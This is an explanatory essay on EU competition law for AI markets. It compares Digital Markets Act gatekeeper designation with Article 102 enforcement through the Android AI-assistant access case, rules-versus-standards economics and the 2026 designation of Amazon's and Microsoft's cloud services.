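# Designating Firms in Advance or Enforcing Case by Case: Overseeing Fast-Changing AI Markets

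## What designation and case-by-case enforcement are, and how to tell whether oversight has kept up

Competition law limits what powerful firms may do to their rivals and customers. Authorities apply those limits in two main ways. Under ex ante designation, an authority uses set criteria to name a firm or service in advance, and listed duties then apply without proof of a violation. Under ex post enforcement, an authority or a private claimant investigates or sues over particular conduct after it has begun, and must show that it broke a general prohibition. The European Union uses both. Its *Digital Markets Act* (2022), or DMA, places duties on designated large platforms, known as gatekeepers, and Article 102 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union forbids any firm from abusing a dominant position. The United States relies largely on lawsuits under its general antitrust statutes.

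Designation and case-by-case enforcement can both end up governing AI products that few people still use, because developers replace their leading models within months. Legislators write designated firms' duties with existing products in mind, and a court usually rules on a product as it stood when the dispute arose.

### Market power, dominance and tipping

Market power is a firm's ability to raise its prices, or worsen its quality or terms, without losing so many customers that the change costs it money. Dominance is the legal term for a large and lasting amount of market power. Dominance applies to a particular market, so an authority must first decide which products compete with each other, a step called market definition. Under the usual test, if a small, lasting price rise would be unprofitable because too many buyers would switch, the products they would switch to belong in the same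 market. The OECD's *Ex ante regulation in digital markets* (2021) reports that authorities have found this test and simple market shares inadequate for digital platforms, which often charge users nothing and serve several groups of customers at once.

Whether a company counts as dominant can depend heavily on how the market is defined. Suppose a company makes 30% of the smartphones sold. It is probably not dominant in a market for smartphones, since the Commission's current guidelines treat dominance as generally unlikely below a 40% share, according to Crowell & Moring's *European Commission publishes landmark guidelines on exclusionary abuses by dominant companies* (2026). But in a market for reaching people who already own one of its phones, its share is 100%.

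Dominance itself is lawful. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the application of Article 102 of the Treaty* (2026) accept that a firm may win a dominant position through skill. The firm then has a "special responsibility" not to distort competition.

Network effects arise when a product becomes more valuable to each user as the number of users grows. They can be direct, as with a messaging app, or indirect, as when a phone with many owners attracts app developers, whose apps then attract more owners. Markets with strong network effects are prone to tipping, in which one firm comes to dominate. According to the preamble to the European Union's *Digital Markets Act* (2022), one firm's lead in scale could at some point make its position unassailable, so authorities should sometimes act before the market reaches that point. A fine may come too late to help. Bougette, Budzinski and Marty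 (2024) observe in *Ex-ante versus Ex-post in Competition Law Enforcement* that no remedy can revive a competitor that anticompetitive conduct has already destroyed.

### One practice under two laws

A phone maker might also write its phones' operating system and ship them with its own AI assistant. Users can activate that assistant with a spoken phrase, and it can access a record of the places they have visited and book a taxi inside another company's app. Users may install rival assistants, but the operating system doesn't let those rivals do any of this. Google's Android is a similar case. In July 2026, the European Commission's *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android* (2026) described rival assistants as having only restricted access to key Android functions, while Google's own AI services had full access.

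Under the DMA, the Commission considers the firm before it looks at the assistant. A company that passes the act's thresholds for size and user numbers must notify the Commission, which presumes that it is a gatekeeper. The company may contest the presumption, but it bears the burden of rebutting it, and the Commission must disregard arguments about market definition or efficiency. The gatekeeper's duties become binding six months after designation. One of them, Article 6(7), closely fits the phone maker's conduct. It requires the gatekeeper to give other providers, free of charge, effective interoperability with the same hardware and software features that its own services use.

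Nobody has to show that rival assistants lost customers, because the DMA's preamble sets the act's aims "independently from the actual, potential or presumed effects" of a gatekeeper's conduct on competition. The phone maker may still take measures to protect the integrity of its system, but only if they are strictly necessary and proportionate and it justifies them. Article 8 also requires it to "ensure and demonstrate compliance".

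That still leaves room for argument over what equal access means for a wake phrase or a taxi booking. The Commission can settle this with a specification decision, which spells out how one gatekeeper must carry out one duty. Its decision on Android covers 11 features relevant to AI services, according to the European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings* (2026). A specification decision carries no fine because it does not find a breach.

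An Article 102 case focuses on the firm's conduct, and the authority bears most of the burden of proof. The authority must define a market and show that the phone maker dominates it. It must then show that withholding access departs from competition on the merits and is capable of excluding rivals. If it succeeds, the phone maker can still offer an objective justification, such as a security risk.

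For a long time it was very hard to prove that a refusal of access was abusive, because the authority usually had to show that rivals could not do business without the access. The Court of Justice of the European Union relaxed that requirement in a dispute over Android Auto, Google's system for using phone apps on a car's screen. In 2018 the energy company Enel asked Google to make its app for finding charging stations work with Android Auto. Google refused, citing security and the lack of a suitable software template, and the Italian competition authority fined it €102 million in 2021. *A refusal by an undertaking in a dominant position* (2025), the Court's judgment, held that such a refusal can be abusive even if the platform is not indispensable to the app and rivals have grown without access. It is enough that the dominant firm developed the platform with third parties in mind and that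 access makes the app more attractive. The law firm Van Bael & Bellis (2025) reads the judgment as still requiring an analysis of effects, but only a cursory one showing that the refusal is capable of causing harm.

The phone maker would probably lose if it argued that its whole operating system is a private tool, since it invites outside developers to write apps for it. It would have a better argument about functions it built for its own assistant and never opened to anyone. The court's reasoning concerns platforms that a firm did not develop solely for its own business, and a wake phrase or an on-device model might not fit that description. Article 6(7) avoids the dispute because the gatekeeper's own use of a feature triggers the duty to share it.

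The two laws also lead to different terms of access. Access under the DMA is free. Under the Android Auto ruling, a dominant firm with no valid excuse must develop the missing template within a reasonable period, but in some circumstances it may charge an appropriate price.

### The AI supply chain

An assistant depends on a chain of suppliers. Specialised chips do the calculations. Cloud companies put those chips in data centres and rent out computing time. Developers use that computing time and large amounts of data to train models, the programs that generate text, images and actions. An assistant is a consumer product that runs on one or more models. The final link is distribution, meaning the phone, browser or messaging app through which a person reaches the assistant. Google operates at several of these links, with its Gemini services, the Chrome browser and Android.

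In chips and cloud computing, the concern is that a few firms control inputs that everyone else needs. CRA's *Insights from the final panel* reports that Andreas Mundt, president of the German competition authority, worried at a 2025 conference that just three firms hold an unprecedented concentration of the world's AI infrastructure. A cloud company with its own models could favour them over its customers' models. Partnerships between large technology companies and model developers are a related problem, which Bougette and colleagues use as an example of a strategy that might lock in a market for a long time, with results that nobody can reasonably predict in the short to medium term.

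Models may be less of a bottleneck. Hans Zenger, of the Commission's chief economist team, suggested at the CRA conference that models may lack strong network effects and could become commodities, which would make distribution a key part of competition. The think tank Bruegel (2026) sees a risk that the market for consumer AI services will tip to a single firm unless regulators use the DMA to prevent it. These positions are compatible, because a model that gains nothing from having more users can still win if it is the only one that phone users can wake on command and use to act inside apps.

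Phones matter especially because about 60% of EU users have an Android device. A Bruegel working paper, *Artificial-intelligence competition in Europe* (2026), identifies four kinds of access that an assistant needs to work well on one: ways for the user to summon it, data about what the user is doing, the ability to carry out actions on the device, and use of the operating system's model resources. Without any of them, even a rival with an excellent model can offer only a chatbot that the user has to remember to open.

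### Three tests of relevance

Oversight can fall behind a market in more than one way, and an authority that passes one test may fail another.

The test of scope is whether the law covers the new product. Article 102 has no list of products, so it applies to any market in which an authority can establish dominance. The DMA applies only to core platform services, the kinds of service for which the Commission can designate a firm. These include operating systems, browsers, virtual assistants, cloud services and messaging, but not AI models as such. The European Parliament has asked the Commission to assess whether the list still fits a market with AI models and chatbots. The gap makes little difference for the phone maker because the duty applies to its operating system, so the Commission can secure access for rival assistants without first deciding what kind of service an assistant is.

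The timing of oversight can be judged by its lag, the time from the start of a practice, or a complaint about it, to a change in the product. EU antitrust investigations into abuse of dominance and anticompetitive agreements last five years on average, according to Paul Weiss' *The European Commission Focuses on Speed and Efficiency* (2025). Appeals can add many more. The Commission opened its investigation into Google's terms for Android phone makers in April 2015, and Google lost its last appeal in July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Court of Justice dismissed appeal in Google and Alphabet v Commission* (2026). But the end of litigation is a poor measure of lag, since a firm may change its product earlier. Google had already resolved the problem with Enel's app by the time of the 2025 judgment, according to Reuters' *Google loses fight on Android Auto access, bodes ill for Big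 Tech* (2025).

Designation does not eliminate lag either. Google's duties for Android have applied since 7 March 2024. The Commission opened specification proceedings on 27 January 2026 and finished them in under six months, but users will only begin to benefit in July 2027, 40 months after the duties took effect.

Whether 40 months is too long depends on how long the thing being regulated lasts. That is many times the life of any particular AI model, but short compared with the life of Android, which has been a main route to phone users for well over a decade. An order about the channel through which all assistants reach their users can therefore still be useful when it arrives late, even though an order about one version of an assistant quickly becomes outdated.

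The last test is whether the content of the duty or remedy still addresses the conduct that matters. Article 6(7) adapts well because it sets a relative standard. If the phone maker's assistant gains a new power next year, rivals become entitled to the same power without any amendment to the law. The detailed measures go out of date more easily. If the phone maker adds a twelfth feature, a decision about 11 might not describe it, and the Commission would then have to rely on the general duty or reopen the proceedings. A decision can also cover the right features but leave the wrong party in charge of them. *Keeping the gate*, a commentary on the Android decision, argues that the decision hands back to Google's parent company, Alphabet, some of the control that the Commission had taken away.

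### Why the two approaches blur

Coates (2020), in *Ex-post and ex-ante rules*, calls the labels "ex-post" and "ex-ante" inaccurate and not particularly helpful. A decision against one firm condemns past behaviour, but it also sets a precedent that other firms follow. The Commission has written extensive guidance with examples of good and bad conduct, and block exemptions, which list conditions under which whole classes of agreement are lawful. Lawyers spend much of their time advising clients on how to comply. Coates argues that this part of competition law is "undeniably ex-ante".

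The Android Auto judgment illustrates his point. It came too late to matter much for Enel's app, but every dominant firm with an open platform now knows that it needs a particular kind of reason to refuse access. The Commission's 2026 guidelines go further, since one of their stated purposes is to help firms assess their own conduct in advance. White & Case's *European Commission softens its presumption-based approach in its final guidelines* (2026) explains that an earlier draft would have allowed the Commission to presume harm from five categories of practice and leave the dominant firm to disprove it. Such a presumption works partly like a listed duty. The Commission softened the approach after heavy criticism, though exclusive dealing still carries a presumption, according to Crowell & Moring.

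Bougette and colleagues define ex ante intervention as action to prevent conduct before it takes place, and ex post intervention as action to stop conduct that an authority has observed. They use the distinction for analysis but concede that real policies are rarely purely one or the other. A fine for past conduct, for example, also deters future conduct. A remedy that governs a firm's behavior for years under supervision is also a mix, because it amounts to regulation of one company.

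Ex ante regimes can create backlogs of their own, as happened when the EU tried advance control on a large scale in traditional competition law. Under a 1962 regulation, firms notified their agreements to the Commission for approval. Bougette and colleagues cite a historian's count of 36,000 notifications in April 1963, for a department that had 78 officials the following year. The EU eventually abandoned the system.

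Designation also has features of case-by-case enforcement. Most of the DMA's duties address conduct from earlier antitrust cases, according to the same paper, so the list partly codifies ex post enforcement. Dominant firms are unlikely to rely on those old strategies in future, the paper argues. The Commission also still has to enforce the duties when a gatekeeper ignores them or reads them narrowly. By CRA's count, it had opened six non-compliance cases under the DMA by late 2025 and issued two decisions finding a breach. Even a specification decision resembles a case, because it concerns one firm, the Commission issues preliminary findings and hears comments, and the firm can challenge the result in court. Article 102 continues to apply to gatekeepers, so the phone maker could face both laws over the same assistant.

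Despite this overlap, the two approaches differ in practice while a dispute is unresolved. Under Article 102, the phone maker may generally keep its rivals out until an authority has proved its case, unless the authority obtains a temporary order. Under the DMA, the phone maker must already provide access and show that it is doing so. But the duty can apply long before the product changes. In the Android case, rival assistants still lacked the required access more than two years after the duty began to apply.

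## When a fixed rule costs less than a case-by-case standard

A rule is a legal command whose content lawmakers settle before people act, such as a speed limit of 55 miles per hour. A standard is a command whose content a court works out when it decides a case, such as a duty to drive with reasonable care. Most duties that follow designation are closer to rules, while the ban on abusing a dominant position is a standard. Economists compare the two largely by asking who pays to work out what the law requires, and how often they pay.

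Ehrlich and Posner (1974), in *An Economic Analysis of Legal Rulemaking*, proposed that lawmakers should choose between rules and standards by total cost. A rule costs more to write, because somebody must research the conduct and settle the details in advance, while a standard costs more to apply, because judges must examine each case and companies must pay lawyers to predict the result. Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, built on this comparison by showing that the frequency of disputes matters, because lawmakers pay for writing a rule once but the extra cost of applying a standard recurs in every dispute.

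Even when disputes are frequent, a fixed rule is not necessarily cheaper than a case-by-case standard if each dispute is different. Fon and Parisi point out in *Codifications and the Optimal Specificity of Legal Rules* that a rule that tried to cover every circumstance would be expensive, and that most of those circumstances would never arise. They report that Ehrlich and Posner expected to find rules mainly where people behave similarly.

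Kaplow also distinguished when lawmakers or courts settle the content of a law from how detailed that content is. A single speed limit is a simple rule that catches some safe drivers and misses some dangerous ones. A lawmaker could instead set different limits in advance for rain, darkness and heavy lorries. Much of the poor fit people blame on rules therefore comes from their simplicity.

### The break-even point

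If a rule and a standard would guide behaviour equally well, the rule is cheaper when

F_R − F_S < n × T × (a_S − a_R)

Here F_R and F_S are the costs of writing the rule and the standard, a_R and a_S are the costs of applying each to one case, n is the number of cases a year, and T is the number of years the rule remains suitable.

Suppose, using invented figures, that the rule costs €20 million to write and the standard costs €2 million. Applying the standard costs €3 million more per case than applying the rule, and two cases arise each year. The rule therefore saves €6 million a year, so it must remain suitable for three years to recover the extra €18 million spent writing it.

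The rule is more attractive when enforcing the standard takes longer. If a case under the standard takes five years longer, and each year of delay causes €1 million in continuing harm, the rule saves another €5 million per case. That raises the annual saving to €16 million and lowers the break-even point to about 1.1 years. On these figures, a rule about AI products would pay for itself even if it became useless partway through its second year.

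But a useless rule stays in force until the legislature changes it, which this calculation ignores. In the meantime, the rule may forbid harmless designs and miss harmful ones. Suppose it stays in force for three years and costs €5 million more per case to apply than a standard. That raises the total cost by €30 million, and the break-even point goes back up to three years. If the legislature takes six years to act, the break-even point is 4.9 years.

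A larger number of cases does little to solve this problem. If d is everything the rule saves per case while it is apt, L is the number of years it lingers, and k is the extra cost per case during those years, the rule pays off only when

T > (F_R − F_S) / (n × d) + (L × k) / d

The first term shrinks as the number of cases, n, rises, but the second does not depend on n. With 20 cases a year instead of two, and a rule that lingers for three years, the break-even point would still be about two years.

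Fon and Parisi found the same tension in a more general model, in which lawmakers choose how detailed to make a law. The best level of detail is where the cost of writing a little more equals the savings and improvements it would bring across all the cases. That level rises with the number of cases and falls with the pace of change. When both increase, the model doesn't determine in general whether a law should be more or less detailed, and AI markets may well be in that position. The model also includes the difficulties of legislating, such as bargaining between parties and fitting a new law into existing ones, which make detail more costly. They probably also keep outdated rules in force longer, since amending a rule requires the same bargaining.

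The formula somewhat overstates the cost of standards because it assigns every case the same cost. Precedent should make later cases cheaper. After the Android Auto judgment, an authority that challenges a similar refusal of access no longer has to prove that the platform was indispensable. If the first case is costly and the next ten are routine, the standard has become something like a rule, with the cost of writing it borne in the first case.

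### Few firms, many decisions

Only a few companies control the phone systems through which AI assistants reach people. This seems at first to be a reason not to write a rule, since so few firms should produce few cases. Large companies can also afford good legal advice, so they would gain less than ordinary citizens from a law that is easy to read.

But the same few firms repeatedly decide whether to give outside developers access to their features. The Commission's Android decision alone dealt with 11 features, and each new feature raises the question of access again. Outside developers are numerous and often small, and it helps them to know in advance what they can demand. The number of "cases" depends on whether an authority could settle all of these access questions in one proceeding.

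Some of the conduct would also be expensive to prove. *The Inference Bottleneck* (Besanson, 2026) models a company that sells access to its AI model while running an application that competes with its customers. Without changing its price, the company can slow its rivals' service, limit how much text they can submit, or reserve its best model for selected partners. This wins users for its own application, but the company loses access fees when rivals leave. In Besanson's analysis, the gap in quality grows with the profit margin on the company's own application and shrinks when access fees are higher or rivals can leave more easily.

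This sort of discrimination is hard for outsiders to observe after the fact, so a court would need costly technical evidence in each case. Besanson instead proposes rules, including equal quality of service and transparency about who gets access to which model. If auditors can measure response times cheaply, such rules could save a lot of money per case.

However, the model has only one supplier, while Besanson counts three major suppliers to businesses in April 2026. Software that lets a customer switch between AI models weakens the incentive to discriminate. Besanson also reports that Microsoft voluntarily reduced the bias in how it routed requests when it moved to several AI models in March 2026. The problem might have ended before a rule against that bias could be written.

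Lawmakers can make a rule last longer by writing it in relative terms, as they did in Article 6(7) of the DMA. Such a rule costs more to apply, because somebody must decide what equal access means for each feature. In the original example, if relative wording cut the saving per case from €3 million to €2 million, the break-even point would rise from 3 years to 4.5. The rule would still save money overall if the duty remained suitable for ten years.

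### Shavell's four factors

The choice also depends on factors the formula leaves out. In *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, Shavell (1983) compared regulation with liability, which makes people who cause accidents pay for the harm afterwards. He identified four factors: who knows more about the risk, whether injurers could pay for all the harm, whether they might escape a lawsuit, and what each system costs to run. He was writing about accidents, but the factors also apply to competition with some adjustment.

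Companies usually know more than a regulator about their own products, so a regulator may misjudge the cost of opening a phone function to rivals and demand too much or too little. Strict liability, which makes injurers pay for all the harm they cause, avoids this problem. Shavell (2005) explains in *Liability for Accidents* that a court then only has to measure the harm, and the company decides which precautions are worth taking. Under a negligence rule, which makes injurers pay only if they took too little care, the court must also know what the right precautions would have been.

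Article 102 resembles negligence more than strict liability. A dominant firm may harm its rivals by offering a better product, and it may justify refusing access on security grounds. The court therefore needs much of the technical knowledge a regulator would need. It can see what happened, but that is a smaller advantage than the general case for liability might suggest.

A firm's inability to pay for the harm it causes is a reason to regulate in advance. Shavell gives the example of a firm with $100,000 in assets that might cause $1 million of harm. The firm can lose only a tenth of the harm it might cause, so it has too little reason to be careful. This problem matters less for the largest technology companies, which can afford very large fines.

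The chance that a firm will escape a lawsuit is a better argument for designation. Shavell gives the example of people who inhale an odourless carcinogen and never learn that anyone has harmed them. Similarly, an AI developer may not know why its assistant responds slowly, and a company that never launched because it expected to be shut out is unlikely to sue. But victims who do notice harm may sue when an authority will not act. Bougette and colleagues point out that private claimants, rather than competition authorities, brought the European Super League and Royal Antwerp football cases, which the EU's highest court decided in 2023.

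Litigation costs money only when there is a dispute, whereas a regulator must also spend money supervising firms that are behaving well. Designation limits this expense by covering only a few companies.

In a companion paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1984), Shavell found that using liability and regulation together is generally better than using either alone, because regulators lack knowledge and those who cause harm may escape suit or be unable to pay.

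### How a rule can improve a standard

Kolstad, Johnson and Ulen (1987), in *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation*, gave another reason to combine liability with regulation. Even if every injurer can pay and every victim sues, a company may not know how much care a court will expect, which can make it too careless or too careful.

Imagine a firm that already takes the socially ideal amount of care, so that spending another €1 million would prevent exactly €1 million of expected harm. The firm thinks there is a 50% chance that a court would find this level of care inadequate. It therefore counts only €500,000 of the prevented harm as its own saving. But the extra care would also lower its chance of losing in court. If its expected accident costs are €20 million and that chance falls by one percentage point, it saves another €200,000. The total is €700,000, which is less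 than €1 million, so the firm will choose less care than is ideal. If the chance falls by five points, the total is €1.5 million, and the firm will choose too much. (These figures are invented, but the calculation follows the paper.)

When firms are very unsure what a court will require, they take too little care, because a little more care barely changes their odds of being held liable. Kolstad and colleagues give the example of genetic engineering, which was then a new technology. A minimum safety requirement helps in such cases because the firm knows that no court will accept less than the minimum, so it takes more care. If the firm was already too careful, the requirement makes the problem worse.

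The paper concludes that the minimum should normally be set below the ideal level of care. Liability pushes firms above the minimum, so a minimum set at the ideal level would lead them to take more care than is ideal. Ewerhart and Schmitz (1998), in a comment with the same title, found that the argument as published in 1990 needed a mild additional assumption.

A phone maker deciding how far to open its system to rival assistants faces similar uncertainty about Article 102. By analogy, lawmakers could write a few duties that forbid the clearest cases of exclusion and leave harder questions to the courts. A modest set would also do less damage if the market changed.

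The DMA does not quite follow this design, because Article 6(7) is stricter on price than Article 102, which sometimes lets a dominant firm charge for access. Kolstad and colleagues also assume that the firm knows exactly what the minimum is. Before the Commission issued its Android decision, Google knew that it owed rivals equal access but could still dispute what that meant, so the duty removed less uncertainty than it would in their model.

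### The value of waiting

A legislature can also wait before passing a law. In *The Value of Waiting in Lawmaking*, Parisi, Fon and Ghei (2001) compare passing a law to making an investment. The legislature spends resources now in the hope of later benefits and cannot recover them if the law turns out to be useless, so the option to wait has value when more information is on its way.

Suppose that a rule costs €20 million and there is an even chance that one firm will come to dominate a market. The rule is worth €60 million if the firm would dominate and nothing if the market would stay competitive anyway. Passing it now has an expected value of €10 million (half of €60 million, minus €20 million). The legislature could instead wait a year, learn which way the market is going, and act only if necessary. If the delay reduces the rule's worth to €50 million, waiting has an expected value of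 €15 million and is the better choice. If the delay reduces it to €30 million, waiting yields only €5 million. In this example, acting now is better whenever a year's delay would destroy more than a third of the rule's value.

Fagan and Khan, who study the timing of legal rules, say the model favours delay when the cost of lawmaking is unrecoverable, the legal environment is becoming more certain, the rule's value is growing, and its immediate benefits are small. In AI, the doubtful condition is that the legal environment is becoming more certain. Waiting a year may show whether phone access matters more than computing power, or only which AI model is leading that month, which will soon be worthless information because of another release.

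The later journal version, *The Value of Waiting in Lawmaking* (2004), includes an extension in which the legislature also learns by putting a law into effect. For example, a narrow access duty on one operating system might show within a year or two whether rivals can use that access, which a market study could only estimate. Such an experiment is harder to justify if the legislature can't easily undo it.

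### Which mistakes last longer

Authorities will sometimes be wrong whether they act early or late. They may forbid harmless or useful conduct (a false positive) or allow harmful conduct (a false negative). In his 1984 article *The Limits of Antitrust*, the American legal scholar Frank Easterbrook argued that false positives are the more serious danger. High profits attract new competitors who wear down a monopoly that a court has wrongly tolerated, but no market pressure corrects a precedent that wrongly condemns a useful practice. Companies that had nothing to do with the case must then give up the practice too.

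The argument depends on how long each mistake lasts. Suppose a harmful practice costs the public €10 million a year until new competitors end it after three years, for a total of €30 million. A mistaken ban costs €4 million a year but lasts 15 years, for a total of €60 million. An authority should then ban the practice only if it is more than two-thirds likely to be harmful. But if no competitors arrive and the harm also lasts 15 years, it costs €150 million, and a ban is worthwhile when the probability of harm is above about 29%.

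Critics of Easterbrook's view reply that markets with strong network effects do not correct themselves in this way. Once a market has tipped to one firm, a newcomer can have the better product and still fail, so high profits attract investors but do not give them a way to enter. A lenient precedent can also last a long time. EU courts' requirement that a platform be indispensable protected refusals of access for many years before the Android Auto judgment relaxed it.

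The disagreement is partly about facts. If AI models are nearly interchangeable and customers can switch between them easily, Easterbrook's argument is fairly persuasive for models. It is much less persuasive for phone operating systems, where few new competitors have succeeded even though profits in that market are large.

### Acting early in AI markets

The case for waiting depends heavily on how competitive AI still appears. *Don't Freeze the AI Race at the Starting Line*, a post on the blog Truth on the Market, describes rivalry among OpenAI, Google, Meta, Anthropic, Mistral and others, and notes that the most visible leader in consumer AI is OpenAI rather than an older technology giant. The blog belongs to the International Center for Law & Economics, a research group generally sceptical of antitrust intervention in technology. The post draws on a 2024 paper by the law professor Jonathan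 Barnett, who warns that early enforcement may suppress harmless practices before anybody has evidence of their effects. Cloud-computing agreements and investments in AI start-ups, for example, may look exclusionary yet help a new firm compete. Discouraging them may also remove the challenge that large companies pose to today's leading AI developers.

That is a good reason for caution about partnerships. It is a weaker argument about distribution, because vigorous competition between model developers doesn't show that they can all reach phone users on equal terms when one of them, Google, controls Android.

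Compass Lexecon's *AI* (2026), which reflects on a discussion at the UK Competition Policy Forum, gives more space to both sides. Compass Lexecon is an economics consultancy that advises clients in competition matters, although the article states that the views are the authors' own. The article notes that the roughly $1 trillion of investment expected in 2026 could be a sign of future concentration, if investors are racing for the profits they expect after a market tips.

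Tipping may be unavoidable where economies of scale are strong enough. The authors are more concerned that the wrong company might win, for instance by tying its AI service to a product people already use. They write that correcting this afterwards would be "extremely difficult to say the least". Dominance might also spread from one service to others in the same ecosystem.

Even so, they are wary of broad rules. The slow response to earlier digital markets shows that doing too little causes harm, but not how much harm doing too much would cause. AI software markets are so young that an authority may struggle to define them, and the important links between markets are easier to see in hindsight. They prefer to study the markets before acting, and they argue that case-by-case enforcement can be quick if authorities use interim measures, which are temporary orders made during an investigation.

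Bougette and colleagues argue that acting in advance works better when authorities already understand a practice and its harm would be irreversible. Acting afterwards works better when a practice's effects are uncertain or firms are likely to find new ways around a rule. They also consider bureaucratic costs, such as lobbying, agencies' concern for their own reputations, and settlements that suit the agency and the company at everyone else's expense. They favour acting afterwards when uncertainty and bureaucratic costs are both high, and acting in advance when both are low.

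In AI, the better choice between a rule and a standard varies along the supply chain. Withholding phone functions from rivals is familiar conduct in an established market, so a duty of equal access could reasonably be a fixed rule. Partnerships between cloud companies and model developers are newer and more varied, and a ban would probably block many useful ones. A few suppliers already dominate chips, but Compass Lexecon's authors see little evidence that existing competition law would be inadequate there, and say the concern so far has been about shortages and resilience.

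The case for early action on phones would be weaker if authorities could open them to rivals later. According to the Compass Lexecon paper, this should be possible because a dominant firm can make its product work with rivals' products even after a market has tipped. That seems technically right, since Android had been dominant for years before the Commission specified access for AI assistants. But later access would be of little use to a rival that had already run out of money.

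## How the EU decides which firms and services are covered

The DMA's duties apply only to the services the Commission names when it designates a gatekeeper. Under Article 3, a gatekeeper must have a significant impact on the EU's internal market, offer a core platform service that is an important gateway for businesses to reach their customers, and hold an entrenched and durable position. The Commission can apply a rule, presuming that a company meets these criteria if its size and user numbers are large enough, or it can apply a standard by investigating the company's position in the market, which takes longer.

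### The list of services

Article 2 lists ten kinds of core platform service: intermediation services (such as marketplaces and app stores), search engines, social networks, video-sharing platforms, messaging services, operating systems, web browsers, virtual assistants, cloud computing and online advertising.

By April 2026 the European Commission had designated seven companies for 23 services, according to its first formal review of the DMA, *Review of Regulation (EU) 2022/1925* (2026). The services included Google Search, Android, iOS and WhatsApp. None was a virtual assistant or a cloud service, although lawmakers had included both in the DMA's list of eligible service types from the start.

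An AI product can also come under the DMA as part of a service that is already designated. In its questions and answers, the European Commission's *DMA Review* distinguishes AI that is an integral part of a designated service, which the existing duties already cover, from a distinct AI service, which might need its own designation. The AI-written summaries at the top of Google's search results would presumably count as part of Google Search, but a separate chatbot app is harder to classify.

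The EU's rules treat established companies and newcomers differently. A gatekeeper that builds a chatbot into its search engine has duties from the first day, while a newcomer with a more popular chatbot may have none. This makes sense because the gatekeeper can push its chatbot on people who came for something else. But the newcomer may also be becoming a gatekeeper.

### Size, users and three years

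*AWS and Azure Face Scrutiny as EU Extends DMA Oversight* (Kirkwood, 2026) gives the numerical thresholds. A company is large enough if its annual EU turnover reached €7.5 billion in each of the last three financial years, or if its average market value was at least €75 billion in the last one. It must also offer the same service in at least three member states. The market value test isn't limited to EU business, so a company with modest European sales can meet it if investors expect the company to grow.

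The service itself must have at least 45 million monthly end users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU. If it has met both thresholds in each of the last three financial years, the Commission presumes that the company's position is entrenched and durable.

An annex to the DMA defines who counts as a user, and the definitions differ between services. A search engine's end users are people who make a query during the month, and its business users are firms whose websites appear in its index. A virtual assistant's end users are people who engage with it during the month, and its business users are developers who make their software available through it. A search engine can therefore gain business users just by indexing more websites, while an assistant has to attract developers.

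A company that meets the thresholds has two months to notify the Commission, which then has 45 working days to designate it. The duties apply six months after designation. These steps take about ten months if everyone uses the full time allowed, but they begin only after the service has had enough users for three years. A service that had enough users from its first month could operate for almost four years before any duty applied. The three-year test keeps companies from being regulated because of a brief surge in popularity, but it also gives a fast-growing service time to become hard to dislodge.

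The company can try to rebut the presumption by arguing that, exceptionally, it does not meet the underlying requirements despite its numbers. If its arguments do not manifestly call the presumption into question, the Commission may reject them within the same 45 working days. If they do call it into question, the Commission may open an investigation, which it aims to finish within five months.

ByteDance argued that TikTok, which it owns, was a challenger to larger companies and not an entrenched platform. The EU's General Court rejected this in July 2024, partly because TikTok had kept growing after Meta and Google launched rival video services. Microsoft had more success with its search engine, Bing. The Commission opened an investigation in September 2023 and decided the following February not to designate Bing, even though it had enough users to meet the thresholds. A company with many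 users may therefore still be too weak compared with its main competitor to count as a gatekeeper.

### Designation below the thresholds

The Commission can also designate a company that does not meet the thresholds, but it must then show that the company meets the three requirements of Article 3, using evidence about its size, user numbers, network effects, access to data, switching costs and ownership of related businesses. Article 17 sets a target of 12 months for this investigation, with preliminary findings after six.

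The Commission designated Apple's iPadOS, the iPad's operating system, in this way. iPadOS had 11 times as many business users as the threshold required but slightly too few end users. The Commission opened its investigation in September 2023 and made the designation in April 2024, less than eight months later. The case was fairly easy because iPadOS nearly met the thresholds and closely resembled the iPhone's operating system, which the Commission had already designated.

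Cloud services were harder to designate because even the two largest in the EU, Amazon Web Services (AWS) and Microsoft Azure, did not meet the numerical thresholds. Kirkwood cites a Bloomberg report that cloud companies had avoided designation because they mostly sell to organisations, which makes individual users difficult to count. A hospital, for example, may be a single customer whose systems hold the records of a million patients.

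On 18 November 2025, the Commission opened an investigation into each of Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services (European Commission, *Commission launches market investigations on cloud computing services*, 2025). In its published reasons, it cited significant market shares and an integrated range of products that could lock customers in, according to MLex's *Amazon, Microsoft decisions on cloud scrutiny published by EU* (2025).

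The preliminary findings followed on 25 June 2026. In *Commission reaches preliminary position that Amazon's and Microsoft's market leading cloud services* (2026), the European Commission reasoned that both companies' existing gatekeeper status for other services demonstrated their impact on the internal market. Their capacity and investment seemed to have far outpaced those of competitors, and their customers appeared to face high switching costs. The Commission also found that the two companies' AI tools and partnerships had become decisive when customers chose a cloud provider, and that AWS and Azure seemed to keep much of the extra demand that AI was creating.

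The European Commission designated both services on 8 December 2026. Its announcement, *Commission designates Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services under the Digital Markets Act*, describes them as gateways for businesses that deliver digital services to consumers in travel, healthcare, finance and retail. The Commission also found that both had held leading positions for nearly two decades and that proprietary technical features made it hard for customers to leave.

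Amazon and Microsoft have six months to comply, until June 2027. The investigations took less than 13 months, slightly longer than the target. But the DMA began to apply in May 2023, so more than four years will have passed before any cloud company has duties under it. Most of that time passed before the Commission opened the investigations.

### The objections to the cloud decisions

Amazon said it would challenge the decision in court, and Microsoft criticised regulators for ignoring Google Cloud's growing power (Foo, 2026, *Amazon and Microsoft ordered to comply with EU’s Big Tech gatekeeper rules*). A court challenge does not automatically suspend a Commission decision, so Amazon must prepare to comply while its case continues.

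The legal dispute is largely about what counts as a gateway. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *EU's Cloud "Gatekeeper" Designation Is Another Overreach Under the DMA* (2026) argues that businesses do not rely on cloud services to reach European consumers, and that the Commission should use Article 102 if particular companies cause harm. Amazon's *Why applying the DMA to cloud would regulate away EU competitiveness* similarly describes the DMA as a framework for two-sided platforms, which connect separate groups of users, as an app store connects developers with phone owners.

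Amazon's argument has some merit. A traveller finds a hotel-booking app through an app store or a search engine, and AWS runs the app but doesn't decide which app the traveller sees. The Commission uses "gateway" more loosely, to mean something a business needs in order to serve its customers at all. An electricity supplier would also fit that definition, although electricity is not on the DMA's list. But cloud computing is on the list, so lawmakers must have expected that some cloud company could qualify. Amazon's point is more persuasive as a criticism of the duties than as an argument that no cloud service can be a gateway.

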